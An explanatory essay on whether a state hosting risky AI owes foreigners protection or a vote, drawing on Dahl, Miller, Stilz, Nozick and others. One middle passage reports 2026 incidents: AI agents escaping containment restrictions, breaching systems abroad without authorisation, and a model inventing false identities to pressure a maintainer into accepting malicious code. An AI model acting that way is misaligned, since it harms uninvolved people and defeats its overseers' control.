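# Protection or a democratic say for people exposed to foreign AI risk

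## What is in dispute when one country's AI endangers people elsewhere?

Advanced artificial intelligence could cause death or damage on a very large scale if people misuse it or lose control of it. This possibility is usually called catastrophic AI risk. A government that lets a company build such a system accepts the risk for its own citizens and, since the damage might spread, for people in other countries who had no part in choosing that government. Philosophers and lawyers disagree about what the government owes those people. Some hold that everyone exposed to the danger should share in the decision. Others reply that outsiders have a right to protection and to a justification, but not to a vote.

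Suppose the parliament of Norland, a democracy of 30 million people, holds an open debate and then licenses a company to build and run a very capable AI system. Each year, the system has a one in a thousand chance of causing a catastrophe that would kill people in many countries, including Norland. Merrow, a distant country of 10 million, would lose a million people. The people of Merrow did not vote for Norland's parliament, and Norland did not consult them about the licence. Norland is the host state, meaning the state that has the risky system on its territory or under its control. The people of Merrow are exposed people, meaning people who live outside the host state and would suffer if the catastrophe happened.

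The numbers are stipulations, not estimates. If the deaths would fall at random, each person in Merrow has a one in ten thousand chance of dying this way each year, and the expected toll from the licence is 1,000 deaths a year there. That average reflects a small chance of a million deaths in a single year, and in nearly all years nobody dies. The chance of such a disaster within thirty years is just under 3 per cent.

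### Who belongs to the demos

The demos is the body of people entitled to take part in a democratic decision. Norland's demos consists of its adult citizens, and for most decisions nobody finds that strange. But the citizens could not have voted on who belongs to the demos, because someone would first have had to decide who could vote on that question, and that decision would have raised the same problem. Political theorists call this the boundary problem.

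Miller (2020), in *Reconceiving the democratic boundary problem*, separates three things that a solution must specify: the constituency (who takes part), the domain (where and to whom the decisions apply) and the scope (which issues the body may decide). Ideally the three match, so that a group of people decides its own affairs for the area where it alone lives. In Norland they don't, because the voters and the reach of the law both stop at the border, while the licence concerns a danger that extends beyond it. Norland could let Merrow's people take part in the decision, or hand such licences to another body. Most of the literature is about who should take part, and two principles dominate it.

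Robert Dahl, an American political scientist, gave the all-affected principle its classic form in 1970, when he wrote that people should be entitled to take part in any government whose decisions affect them. Miller illustrates the principle with a residents' association that decides to plant trees and repaint the buildings in a neighbourhood. The association cannot order anyone to do anything, but a person who lives there should surely be able to turn up and give an opinion, and the natural explanation is that the result will affect her. As Fung and Gray (2024) recount in *The All-Affected Principle*, Dahl thought this very likely the best general principle of inclusion that anyone would find, and he saw almost at once that it could give foreigners a claim to vote. A friend in Latin America had told him, half seriously, that his people should vote in United States elections because those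 elections mattered so much to his country.

The idea has a much older slogan, *quod omnes similiter tangit, ab omnibus comprobetur* ("what touches all alike must have the approval of all"). It comes from a passage on guardians in the sixth-century Code of the emperor Justinian. If several people held joint guardianship of a child, a court had to summon all of them before it could end the arrangement, as a contributor to Liberty Fund's *Magna Carta* (2015) explains. Medieval lawyers saw a general point about due process in this rule and extended it to explain why representatives in the early parliaments could bind the people who had sent them. *A Romano-Canonical Maxim, 'quod omnes tangit,' in Bracton* (Post 1946) connects the maxim with royal writs that called on communities to send representatives to Parliament. Towards the end of the thirteenth century the kings of England and France needed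 extraordinary taxes and could not raise them without the consent of nobles, prelates and lesser communities. The guardians already held authority over the child, and the taxpayers already lived under the king. Merrow's people are in neither position towards Norland, so anyone who wants to apply the maxim to them has to extend it again.

The all-subjected principle is narrower. In Dahl's 1989 wording, the demos should include "all adults subject to the binding collective decisions of the association". Suppose a woman has lived in a foreign town for twenty years, pays its taxes and can be fined for breaking its bylaws, but has no vote there. On this principle she has a complaint, regardless of how much any particular bylaw matters to her. Miller notes that "subject" is ambiguous, since it can mean that the law binds a person or that officials can force her to comply. The difference hardly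 matters for Norland's licence, which places the company under conditions that Norland can enforce and orders nobody in Merrow to do anything.

Merrow's people therefore have a claim to participate if being affected is enough, but not if only subjection counts. The two principles do not always differ this sharply. Robert Goodin, in a chapter of Fung and Gray (2024), *Subjection, Interaction, Power, and Domination*, points out that states claim the right to punish foreigners abroad for counterfeiting their currency or planning terrorism. He concludes that the all-subjected principle would also greatly enlarge the electorate, at least for laws of that kind, which do not include the licence.

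In most years the licence does Merrow no damage, and it is also unclear whether a danger that never comes about "affects" anyone. On the most inclusive view Fung and Gray describe, a person should have influence over any decision that could possibly affect any of her interests, including one that exposes her to a one in ten thousand chance of death. Stricter views count only effects on especially important interests, or on those that justice protects. Staying alive is clearly such an interest, so these views would exclude Merrow only if a chance of death does not count as an effect.

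### Four things Merrow might demand

Suppose that Merrow's people write to Norland about the licence. They could ask for any of the following:

- Do not endanger us. Norland should refuse the licence unless something justifies the risk, keep the remaining risk as low as it reasonably can, and pay compensation if the catastrophe happens.
- Give us your reasons. Norland should weigh deaths in Merrow fairly against jobs and profits at home, and be able to show how it did so.
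- Hear us. Norland should take evidence from Merrow before it decides, and let Merrow challenge the decision afterwards.
- Let us vote. Norland should give Merrow's people, or representatives they choose, a share in the decision itself.

Norland could grant one of these and refuse the rest. A cautious government might keep Merrow safe without ever explaining anything to it. A reckless one might publish its reasoning at length, or hold hearings and then do what it had already planned. People who have a vote can be outvoted and remain in as much danger as before.

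Anna Stilz, a political theorist whose chapter also appears in Fung and Gray, distinguishes substantive from procedural justification. Substantive justification is the duty to take the affected people's interests into account and aim for a fair balance in the decision. Procedural justification is the duty to give those people institutional influence over the decision, for instance through a vote. The demand for reasons falls under substantive justification, and the demand for a vote falls under procedural justification.

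Hearings are harder to classify. Stilz does not count them as democratic participation. She observes that a benevolent monarch might consider his subjects' interests, allow them advocates and listen to their pleas, yet they would still have no power over his decisions. Fung and Gray count a right to speak at a council meeting as a form of influence, and they see a weaker, passive form in a rule that requires officials to review how a decision will affect others. "A say" is a convenient term for everything from being consulted to holding a vote, which is its strongest common form, but it can hide disagreement. Two people who both want Merrow to have "a say" may want very different things.

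Under the protection view, a host state owes exposed people protection against unjustified danger and reasons for any danger that remains. It does not owe them a vote, and people who hold the view disagree about whether it owes them a hearing.

Miller comes close to the protection view. He writes that, in general, a person whose interests are at stake in someone else's decision can demand that the decision-makers give those interests due consideration. Sometimes she should also be consulted directly, and in fewer cases still she may have a right to a place in the deciding body. Stilz discusses factories in Peru whose pollution blows into Bolivia, and suggests that an international commission might protect the Bolivians better than a joint vote would. The commission would let affected interests be represented and let people appeal its rulings, but would not give them direct influence over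 the outcome. Miller leaves room for exceptions, and Stilz says she has not made an all-things-considered case against global democracy, so the protection view as stated here is a little firmer than either of its best sources.

### Where the risk comes from

Political theorists worked on cases like Merrow's long before AI became a concern. The standard example is a nuclear power station close to a border. Fung and Gray open with an example from a novel, in which a billionaire in Texas fires sulphur into the upper atmosphere to cool the planet, which helps some countries and harms others.

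One thing AI adds is the scale of the possible harm. The fullest official survey is the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, produced with help from more than 100 experts, including nominees from over 30 countries. Two of the dangers it covers, malicious use and loss of control, could become catastrophes of the kind Norland risks. In 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological or chemical weapons. The report defines loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it. Based on evidence published before December 2025, it concludes that the systems of the time were not capable of this but were improving in relevant skills such as working autonomously. For risks that depend on future capabilities, the evidence consists of modelling exercises,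 laboratory studies and theoretical argument, none of which yields a dependable yearly probability.

Neither danger is likely to stay in the country where a company built the model. An engineered disease would spread with travellers. Some developers also publish a model's weights, the numerical values that make it work, so that anyone can download and run it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that a developer cannot recall such a model after release, and that users can run it where nobody is monitoring them. The benefits are spread less evenly. At least 700 million people use the leading systems every week, but adoption probably remains below 10 per cent across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. A person can therefore be exposed to the risk while getting very little from the technology.

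Only a few countries host the developers at the frontier. OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic are all American companies, and most of their nearest rivals are Chinese. About four people in five live in neither country, which puts them roughly where Merrow is. (China holds no competitive national elections, so a demand to vote there would raise difficulties of its own. Norland is a democracy in order to keep those out of the way.)

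Cross-border risk from AI became real on a small scale in 2026. *AI agents are going rogue*, in Tom's Guide, reports that four American companies, Google, Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI, acknowledged that their models had entered real computer systems without authorisation during research or security tests. Google, Meta and Anthropic traced their cases to test environments that should not have been connected to the internet. OpenAI's agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, had got around the restrictions meant to contain them. By late September, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations that its models might have affected them.

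Some of the systems the agents reached were abroad. The agents broke into a data portal of Australia's public health insurer. *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* (Smalley and Greig, 2026) quotes the company calling this kind of incident "an emerging global challenge". The agents also left roughly 17,000 posts on a German wiki for software developers that had received about 20 edits in the previous ten years, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026).

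The evidence in a Canadian case is weaker. Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026) lists some crude and apparently failed attempts to hack Canada's national library and archives. The researchers who found them thought they resembled the work of OpenAI's agents but could not confidently attribute them. In another case in the timeline, it is not obvious which country was the host, because an American company, Anthropic, had built the model and a British government institute was testing it. During the test, the model, Mythos 5, invented false identities to pressure a real software maintainer to accept malicious code.

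None of these episodes came near a catastrophe, and from what the companies have disclosed, none fits the definition of lost control in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Critics of the industry attribute many of them to ordinary security lapses. Either way, people in Australia and Germany had to deal with the results of tests in which they had no part. They also could not count on hearing about such incidents promptly. In October OpenAI disclosed four more. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company rated two of them critical and had not discovered them until months after they happened.

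In November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco, where the company has its headquarters, under the state's own unfair competition law. He asked the court to make sure that any further development or testing is safe. Bonta said that OpenAI had admitted to more than 80 incidents of "loss of control", a looser use of the phrase, and had not supplied the details his office asked for. OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out for a problem every major laboratory had identified. The Bulgarian news site Actualno covered the case in *Калифорния съди OpenAI* ("California sues OpenAI").

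## Why might exposure to risk give no right to a vote?

A supporter of the protection view can accept most of what Merrow's people say. The licence might kill them, Norland must take that seriously, and Norland would wrong them by ignoring it. She denies only that this gives them a vote. In a form close to Miller's, her argument runs as follows:

1. When a decision affects a person's interests, whoever makes it must give those interests due consideration.
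2. A decision-maker can give someone's interests due consideration without letting that person take part in the decision.
3. So having interests at stake in a decision does not by itself entitle anyone to take part in it.

Miller cites Ludvig Beckman's book *The Frontiers of Democracy* (2009) for the first step. The second step relies on a distinction that López-Guerra drew in *Should Expatriates Vote?* (2005), between a right to just treatment by a group whose decisions affect our interests and a right to participate in those decisions. López-Guerra was writing about citizens who have moved abroad, and he thought democratic ideals count against letting them keep the vote. An emigrant may still own a house in her old country and have elderly parents there. On his distinction, that country must treat her justly, but it could do so without giving her a vote.

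The argument's first two steps show that Norland could meet one obligation to Merrow without giving Merrow a vote, but they leave open whether Norland also owes Merrow a vote. To close this gap, a supporter of the view can give cases in which people have a great deal at stake but plainly no claim to a say. She can also argue that nobody has found a good reason why being affected by a decision should entitle someone to a vote on it.

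### Suitors, job candidates and bidding firms

The best-known case comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick, in a section of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (Nozick 1974) headed "Having a Say Over What Affects You". Four men propose to the same woman. Her answer will matter enormously to all four and to anyone else who hoped to marry one of them. Nozick asks whether anyone would suggest that she and the four men vote on whom she should marry. He concludes that some ways of importantly affecting other people's lives are "within the rights of the affecter".

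Stilz, in *Self-Determination and the All-Affected Principle*, considers two ways that defenders of the all-affected principle have tried to repair it. Mark Warren, in his chapter of Fung and Gray, counts only effects on a person's self-determination and self-development. But a man surely has an interest of that kind in marrying the woman he loves, so he would still get a say in her decision. Other writers would give people influence in proportion to their stakes, so that the woman gets the largest share and her suitors, parents and friends get smaller ones. Stilz doubts that the others should get any share at all, though she thinks the woman owes it to her suitors to consider their interests and turn them down without needless cruelty. The example illustrates the wider argument that people affected by a decision can have a claim to be considered without having a claim to take part in it.

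Miller gives two cases of his own. A selection committee should consider every applicant for a job impartially, but nobody thinks the applicants should sit on the committee. When several firms bid for a government contract, their employees may have a great deal of money at stake, but they too should have no part in the award. One might object that applicants do influence the committee by sending in their credentials. Miller answers that this is a different sense of "influence", because it doesn't involve taking part in the decision. More generally, he argues that letting affected people take part is often a good way to promote everyone's welfare, but sometimes it would bias a decision that ought to be impartial.

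Stilz extends the point to institutions. Harvard University rejected 35,315 applicants in 2016, more than its students and faculty combined. If the applicants had been allowed to vote on admissions, they would probably have admitted themselves, and the university would have found it very hard to go on teaching. Harvard may not turn people away because of their race, religion or sex, since everyone has a claim of justice to a fair chance of higher education. Within those limits, Stilz thinks the choice belongs to Harvard alone.

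These cases prove the third step as worded, because even one person with a lot at stake and no claim to a say shows that having a lot at stake does not guarantee a say. The cases prove nothing yet about Merrow, where something other than the size of the stakes might support a vote. The examples that supporters of the all-affected principle often give are inconclusive too. They point to the exclusion of women from the vote before the twentieth century, or to a power station on a border. Miller replies that other principles can account for these examples. Parliaments affected women's interests, but they also made laws that women had to obey, so their exclusion was just as wrong under the all-subjected principle. The neighbours of a power station might complain about the danger without saying anything about votes.

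### Who decides, and how

In Stilz's terms, the dispute is about procedural justification, not substantive justification. Stilz observes that almost every moral theory accepts that Norland must weigh Merrow's interests fairly, including theories on which people's only duties to strangers are not to seriously harm them or violate their rights. The all-affected principle would add nothing new if it required only this, but most of its defenders want affected people to have influence over the decision itself. In *The All-Affected Principle and Global Political Legitimacy*, Macdonald explicitly defends it as a principle for distributing political power within institutions, which she distinguishes from ethical advice about what powerful people should consider.

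Laura Valentini (2024), in *Who Should Decide?*, separates three questions about any decision: who should make it, how they should make it, and what they should decide. Suppose Marc wants to give some money to charity. He should decide, because it is his money. He should choose by considering how important each charity's work is and how effectively the charity does it. Several charities would probably be good choices, and some corrupt ones would be bad. A stranger could tell him that he had chosen carelessly, or chosen a fraud, without claiming that the choice was hers.

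For Norland, the "who" question is whether its parliament alone should rule on the licence. The "how" question is whether parliament must weigh deaths in Merrow, and the "what" question is whether granting the licence is the right decision. On the protection view, Merrow's interests can shape the answers to the last two questions but don't settle the first. Valentini largely agrees. She thinks the all-affected principle answers the "how" question better than the "who" question.

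She finds that it has exceptions even as an answer to "how". A university's hiring decision affects the applicants most, yet the committee should not ask which of them needs the job most. It should treat them fairly and professionally and pick the best candidate. This complicates the first step of the argument, because the consideration "due" to someone depends on what the decision is for. It doesn't help Norland, though, because the purpose of licensing a dangerous machine doesn't justify ignoring the people it might kill.

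Valentini, an Italian then living in Britain, also compares her exclusion from two votes in 2016, the British referendum on leaving the European Union and the American presidential election. She thought the American result mattered more, since she could leave Britain (and later did) but could not escape the effects of an American presidency. Yet her exclusion from the referendum troubled her more. One reason she gives is that Britain could easily have let long-term European residents vote, while giving everyone affected a vote for president would be unworkable. The other is that these residents had moved to Britain on terms that the referendum could change without them.

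Valentini's second reason does not apply to Merrow, whose people never had any such understanding with Norland. Her first applies only weakly, because sharing a decision about one licence with one other country would be much easier than letting the whole world elect a president. So someone could accept everything she says and still favour a vote for Merrow. She claims that no single principle settles who should decide, and that the answer depends on the values at stake and on what is feasible. That counts against both a general right of affected people to vote and a general rule against giving them one.

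### Does anything connect being affected with a vote?

People who think Merrow should have a vote need to give a reason, and Miller finds two kinds. The first is that if people take part, the outcome will probably serve their interests better. He is sceptical, because a minority can vote without changing the outcome. The second is that imposing a collective decision on people is legitimate only if they could take part in a procedure that justified it. This reason applies even to people who are outvoted, because they had their chance to argue. Miller replies that having interests at stake does not seem enough to justify this demand, and that people can ordinarily claim only due consideration. His reply relies more on a judgement about what people may reasonably demand than on a further argument, so someone who does not share the judgement has little reason to accept it.

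Stilz says more about the second kind of reason, especially the idea that a vote makes people self-governing. On this view, each of us has an interest in being the author of our own life, and government decisions threaten that authorship because they shape our lives whether we like it or not. If we can help to make those decisions, they become partly ours. So if foreign governments also shape our lives, we need a share in their decisions too.

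Stilz thinks the argument fails when it concludes that people should have a vote. In a world electorate of seven billion people, one person's vote would control nothing, and that person could still live under policies they had always opposed. A tiny share of collective control is a poor substitute for personal control. At dinner with a large group of friends, for example, you have more control over your meal if you order it yourself than if the whole table votes on what you will eat.

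This objection may also apply to voters in Norland, since each has one vote among millions and no more control over the licence than a person in Merrow has. If that made votes pointless, nobody in Norland would need one either. Stilz answers that people govern themselves when their institutions reflect commitments they share. She often disagrees with her colleagues about whom to hire, for example, but she wants the department to decide by its own procedures, and she would feel disrespected if the dean appointed her favourite candidate instead. On this account, Norland's citizens, including those who opposed the licence, can regard it as the act of a political enterprise they value. People in Merrow share no such enterprise with Norland, and giving them a vote would not create one, so they could not regard the licence in this way.

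She supports this with an imaginary case set in 1945. The United States, having justly occupied part of Germany, decides to annex it instead of handing it back. To make this legitimate, it holds a referendum in which Germans and Americans have equal votes. A majority made up almost entirely of Americans approves, so the Germans lose their country despite having had a vote. This is a good counterexample to the idea that an equal vote always gives people self-government. It has less force against a modest arrangement in which Merrow kept its own institutions and shared only in decisions about licences like this one.

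Bengtson and Lippert-Rasmussen (2021), in *Why the all-affected principle is groundless*, make a broader objection. They look for a reason why being affected by a decision, rather than something else about a person, should give her a right to help make it. They find three in the literature: a vote protects her interests, lets her govern herself, and promotes welfare. They then propose two of their own, fairness and equal relations between people. They argue that all five fail, and that the principle therefore appears to have no ground.

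Bengtson and Lippert-Rasmussen conclude, more cautiously than their title suggests, that we should withhold belief in the principle, look for a reason nobody has yet identified, or both. Rejecting five candidate reasons can't rule out a sixth, but it does shift the burden of proof. Before this, a supporter of the protection view had to explain why affected people should not have a vote. If the paper is right, a supporter of a vote for Merrow has to supply the missing reason or base the claim on something besides being affected.

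Miklosi (2012), in *Against the Principle of All Affected Interests*, tries to explain why exclusion can look wrong even if the principle is false. He says arguments for global democracy do not specify clearly enough what is wrong with being affected by a decision and having no part in it. In some of these cases, he thinks inequality, rather than exclusion, accounts for the whole wrong. Suppose Norland is rich and Merrow is poor, so Norland's choices can upend life in Merrow, while Merrow's choices have little effect on Norland. Giving people in Merrow a vote in Norland might be one response, but so might anything that made the two countries less unequal.

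Miklosi's diagnosis fits part of the AI case well, because few countries host the leading developers, but it can't explain all of Merrow's complaint. Suppose Merrow became as rich as Norland and licensed an equally dangerous system of its own. The two countries would then stand on equal terms, and people in both would be in more danger than before. Merrow's people could still complain that somebody is endangering them, and under the protection view, Norland should put that right.

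### Limiting the decision instead of enlarging the electorate

In *Defining the demos*, Ben Saunders (2012) says we should worry less about who makes a decision and more about what the decision-makers may do. He argues that democracy is about a people acting together, so only agents can have a vote, and not everyone with interests is an agent. If interests alone were enough, a baby in Merrow would have a vote, because she has as much to lose from the licence as her parents do.

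Individuals may ordinarily run their own lives as long as they do not harm others. Saunders thinks a group may likewise regulate its affairs for its members' benefit but should not harm outsiders. He calls the way the group was formed arbitrary from a democratic point of view, but this does not much concern him. If the group respects the limit, outsiders do not need to be part of it, and he would enlarge the electorate only where harm cannot be avoided.

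An earlier summary of the argument, *GPTW* (Saunders 2008), explains why insiders and outsiders differ. Democratic decisions often burden some citizens for the sake of others. A motorist in Norland who loses this year's vote on fuel tax still has reason to accept the result, because a fair system gives him a chance of winning on something else later, and because he gains in the long run from living in a society that can coordinate. Merrow's people bear the burden of the licence but get neither benefit.

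Saunders concludes from this that Norland should not burden the people affected, or should compensate them if it does, though one could instead conclude that they should have a vote. He contrasts his position with that of Robert Goodin, who saw compensation as an inferior substitute for enfranchisement, whereas Saunders sees it as the ideal. He points out that we think people must not harm others in certain ways, but not that they must give a say to everyone their actions might affect.

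This is a demanding form of the protection view. A government that followed it might have to refuse the licence outright, whereas one that gave Merrow a vote could go ahead whenever its own side won. How demanding it is depends on what counts as an injury. Almost any policy of a large country leaves somebody abroad worse off, and Saunders, in his earlier wording, forbids only "certain setbacks". Death is surely one of these, but he does not say in either summary whether a one in ten thousand chance of death is one too.

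### When the decision is outside anyone's rights

The comparison has favoured Norland so far, but Nozick's lesson covers only effects that a person has a right to cause. The woman has a right to refuse four proposals, and Harvard has a right to reject most of its job candidates. On Stilz's own theory, Norland has no right to expose ten million foreigners to a chance of death if the danger is serious enough. She holds that a people's right to govern itself does not extend to decisions that significantly harm others or threaten their essential rights. If Norland has no such right, we can learn little from the suitors and the job candidates about what Merrow may demand.

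Miller's examples have a further weakness when applied to the licence. The committee excludes applicants because they have a stake in the result and its own members, ideally, do not. Norland's voters do have a stake, since they will get the jobs and the tax revenue. When they grant the licence, they are more like a bidding firm that awards itself the contract.

Still, it does not follow that Merrow's people should vote. Suppose Harvard does exceed its rights by rejecting a woman because she is Black. It must then assess her fairly and perhaps pay her damages, but it doesn't have to give her a seat on the admissions committee. Her complaint is that Harvard had no right to reject her for her race, and a vote on admissions would not have answered that complaint. Likewise, if the licence violates the rights of Merrow's people, putting it to a joint vote would leave the violation in place, and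 30 million Norlanders could outvote 10 million people from Merrow. In this respect the difference between the licence and the suitors supports the protection view, because it makes the complaint one about rights, which a majority should not be able to vote away.

However, the domestic examples all involve a legal system that has authority over the decision-maker and that the affected person shares. A rejected applicant in the United States has no say in Harvard's decision, but she can take Harvard to court, and as a citizen she can vote for the legislature that writes the law against discrimination. Merrow's people have no such say in Norland's rules. Anyone who applies these examples to foreigners has to find something that serves the same purpose across a border.

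### The reply of the principle's defenders

Defenders of the all-affected principle can reply that the suitors are not a counterexample. The principle, as Goodin explains in his chapter of Fung and Gray, covers who should vote on matters that ought to be settled by a vote, not which matters those are. Every democracy needs a separate principle of limited government that keeps some matters, such as marriage, from being decided by the majority. Goodin takes no position on where the limits lie or whether they protect associations as well as individuals, but he says that whatever limits apply at home should apply in the same way to a larger electorate.

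He argues that neighbours had reason to vote on joint rules because living close together made their dealings more frequent, wide-ranging, deep and certain. Those features now depend much less on distance. He therefore proposes a higher tier of government, with limited powers, in which everyone affected by what states do beyond their borders would have a vote. Local questions would stay with local voters.

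Merrow is an awkward case for this reasoning. Its people may have no regular dealings with Norland. They are connected by a single possible event, which would be extremely grave but is unlikely in any given year. On Goodin's list, this connection scores very high for depth and low for everything else. Goodin allows that a one-off encounter can matter more than many routine ones, as with a patient and her oncologist, but few people would say that this makes the two of them a natural electorate.

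*The All-Affected Principle Reconsidered* (Hultin Rosenberg, 2020) limits the principle by defining the demos as everyone affected by the foreseeable consequences of decisions that the state has the legal authority and capacity to make. A liberal state has no authority to choose anyone's husband, so the suitors are excluded. But Norland's parliament has legal authority to grant the licence, and the risk is foreseeable, so Merrow's people would seem to be included.

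A third version would apply the principle only to decisions that nobody has a right to make alone. The woman could still choose her own husband and Harvard its own students, but a country could not decide alone to grant a licence that endangers another country. Stilz objects that restrictions of this sort are ad hoc. She is responding to a 2014 paper in which Valentini limited the principle to decisions "in principle open to democratic adjudication". Stilz asks why individuals and universities may decide some things alone despite the effects on others, but political communities may not. Her example is the Navajo Nation choosing whether its elementary schools will teach in English only or in Navajo. The choice affects textbook sellers and English teachers elsewhere, but she thinks it belongs to the Navajo Nation alone. If we accept that, an account of people's rights already determines who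 votes, and the all-affected principle adds nothing.

Valentini now doubts the restricted principle. If job applicants are excluded from the hiring decision, the principle seems to imply that the whole department should make it. But a small committee, or one that includes outside experts, may be just as good, depending on the department. She argues that when the restricted principle gives the right answer, it only happens to match what other values recommend.

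The charge of being ad hoc is fair against someone who adds exceptions only to escape Nozick, but less fair against Goodin, who needs a principle of limited government anyway. It also does not apply to the licence. Stilz asked why a political community should not have the right to decide alone, and she has answered that herself for decisions that threaten the essential rights of outsiders. She and Goodin agree that Norland may not simply do as it likes, but Goodin wants the affected people to vote, while Stilz would rather have international courts or oversight bodies hold Norland to its duties.

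The restricted principle does not settle this in Goodin's favour. Even if nobody may do a thing alone, it does not follow that everyone affected may do it by majority vote. A village has no more right to vote to poison someone's well than a single villager has to poison it. But few licensing decisions will be as clear as that one. If the system might also cure diseases, reasonable people will disagree about whether that benefit justifies a one in ten thousand chance of death each year, and someone has to decide.

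Stilz considers a form of this worry, that perhaps everyone affected should decide where each community's rights end, rather than a judge or a group of experts. The political theorist Arash Abizadeh has argued that the self-government of separate peoples derives from that of a "global demos". Stilz replies that no procedure has authority if it overrides certain core rights, including the right of a community like the Navajo Nation to govern itself. A world majority's decision to abolish Navajo self-government would give the Nation's members no reason to obey. This is a persuasive defence of Navajo schools, but it does not protect Norland in the same way, because endangering foreigners is not part of any people's core right to govern itself. On Stilz's own account, then, Norland should not be the final judge of whether its licence is fair to Merrow.

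### What the authors concede

None of the main authors rules out a say for outsiders altogether. Miller would sometimes consult them and, less often, include them. He thinks the all-subjected principle is usually the best guide to who should be included, and that principle would leave Merrow out. But he also says that some decisions should move up to a higher body, and that two political units might even merge if neither can act without serious consequences for the other.

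Stilz concedes that states can have a duty to join global institutions where basic justice depends on their cooperation, and she suggests that oversight bodies might need proportionate representation from non-Western states. She also leaves the public equality argument for democracy unanswered. On this argument, even a wise and kind ruler who looked after everyone's interests would wrong his subjects by denying them a vote, because doing so marks them as inferior or treats their judgement as worthless. Stilz accepts that, for this reason, justice within a state often requires voting. She says that whether the same is true between states depends on whether global inequalities brand some people as inferior and whether an equal vote is the best remedy.

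Merrow's people could make that point even if Norland took great care of them. Norland's parliament would be deciding how much danger is acceptable for all of them, and the opinions of people in Merrow about their own lives would have no weight in the decision. Bengtson and Lippert-Rasmussen reject equal relations as a ground for the all-affected principle, but the complaint from public equality need not rest on that principle. It could rest on the standing of the two peoples towards each other, much as Miklosi's does.

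Treating the complaint as one of rights also raises a difficulty. A claim-right consists in a duty that someone else owes the holder, and the holder can often choose whether to release them from it. A surgeon who has considered her patient's interests perfectly must still not operate if the patient refuses. If the right against being endangered were like that, each person in Merrow would hold a veto over the licence, which is far more than a vote. Supporters of the protection view will prefer to compare this right to pedestrians' right that drivers take care, which does not allow any pedestrian to forbid traffic.

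## When does imposing a risk on someone wrong them?

A driver who keeps to the speed limit and watches the road does not wrong the pedestrians she passes, although she might kill one of them. A man who fires a gun into a crowded square wrongs the people there even if he hits nobody. Both impose a risk, meaning that they expose someone else to a chance of harm that person did not choose. Supporters of the protection view want Merrow's people to be protected against unjustified danger, so they have to explain which dangers are unjustified, and whether Norland is more like the driver or the gunman.

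If Merrow's people have only a right not to be killed, Norland violates it only when the catastrophe happens. Until then they would have no complaint, and afterwards the people with the strongest complaint would be dead. Steigleder, in *Risk and Rights*, therefore finds it plausible at first glance that a person with a right not to be harmed also has a right not to be exposed to the risk of harm. But he adds that nobody could live with such a right if it had no exceptions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) gives the example that driving in a person's town very slightly raises her chance of dying. If she had a right against any increase, she could keep every car off the road, and so could each of her neighbours.

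Comparing total harms and benefits, without considering rights, ignores who gains and who is in danger. Norland would multiply the chance of the catastrophe by the number of deaths, get 1,000 expected deaths a year in Merrow, and ask whether the licence does enough good to outweigh them. By this method, high enough profits in Norland would justify the deaths even if Merrow gained nothing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a choice between exposing one person to a 90 per cent chance of death and exposing each of a hundred people to a 1 per cent chance. Someone who only minimises expected deaths must choose the first, because it carries 0.9 expected deaths rather than 1, even though that one person will very likely die.

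### Paying for the danger

In the fourth chapter of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Nozick pictures each person's rights as a boundary around her and asks whether others may cross it without her consent if they compensate her fully. Full compensation leaves her no worse off than if they had left her alone, so she can seem to have nothing to complain about.

Nozick thinks that someone who imposes a risk on others without their consent often wrongs them, even if she compensates them for any harm. Suppose a company would pay up to $500 to store waste in your field, and you would accept anything above $100. If the company has to ask you first, you will settle on a price somewhere in between. If it may dump the waste and compensate you later, it owes you only $100 and keeps the rest of the gain. Compensation for harm can also leave fear uncompensated. A man who hears that someone may break his arm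 next month, and will pay him $2,000 if it happens, will probably spend the month in dread. If the attack never comes, he gets nothing for his fear. Nozick adds that no payment can make up for some injuries, and that the person who causes an injury may not have the money to pay.

But he would not forbid every crossing that lacks consent. People cause accidents despite the best intentions, and often nobody can tell in advance who will be hurt. He would sometimes let people go ahead and compensate the victims later, but only where getting consent first is impossible or very expensive. Norland could not use this excuse for failing to ask Merrow's government, which it can easily contact, though it would have a better excuse for not asking ten million people one by one.

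Nozick asks how small a chance of harm must be before imposing it no longer violates anyone's rights. He finds no principled way to set a limit on the chance multiplied by the size of the harm. People who believe in natural rights think that stealing even a pin violates the owner's rights. But if the limit were the harm of losing a pin, almost any chance of death would exceed it, which would again mean forbidding cars. He says that nobody has yet produced a satisfactory alternative.

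That leaves a government three policies for a risky activity: forbid it, allow it if the people actually harmed receive compensation, or allow it if everyone exposed does. If Norland paid only for actual harm, it would pay nothing in most years and then owe compensation for a million deaths. If it paid for exposure, it would owe everyone in Merrow something every year. At an invented price of $500 for a one in ten thousand chance of death, the bill would be $5 billion a year. Nozick suggests that paying everyone exposed may be the next best thing when the harm is death, since the dead cannot receive compensation.

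Paying people for every small risk would be impractical, so Nozick also considers a proposal by Charles Fried, an American legal scholar. Fried thought people would agree to let each other impose the normal risks of everyday life, because each gains the same freedom in return. Nozick replies that this is unfair to children who die before they can use that freedom. Merrow has a similar complaint, since it bears the risk from Norland's project and runs no comparable project of its own.

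Two of Nozick's examples bear on what Norland could demand if Merrow somehow stopped the licence. Nozick thinks that people who forbid an epileptic to drive, to protect themselves, should compensate the driver for the disadvantage, because driving is an ordinary and important part of life. But residents who stop a manufacturer from using an unusually dangerous process do not owe him his lost profits. Norland's company looks much more like the manufacturer than the driver.

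Nozick wrote this as part of a defence of the minimal state. Warren (2026) argues in *The Background, Failure, and Aftermath of Nozick’s Attempt to Justify the State* that the defence fails at every step. Even if Warren is right, anyone who believes in rights against harm still faces the difficulty about risk.

### A right that a fair exchange can override

In *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003), the Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson proposes that everyone has a prima facie right not to be exposed to risk. This right can be overridden if the exposure is part of an equitable system of risk-taking that works to the exposed person's advantage. He later developed the idea in a chapter on fair exchanges of risk in *The Ethics of Risk* (2013).

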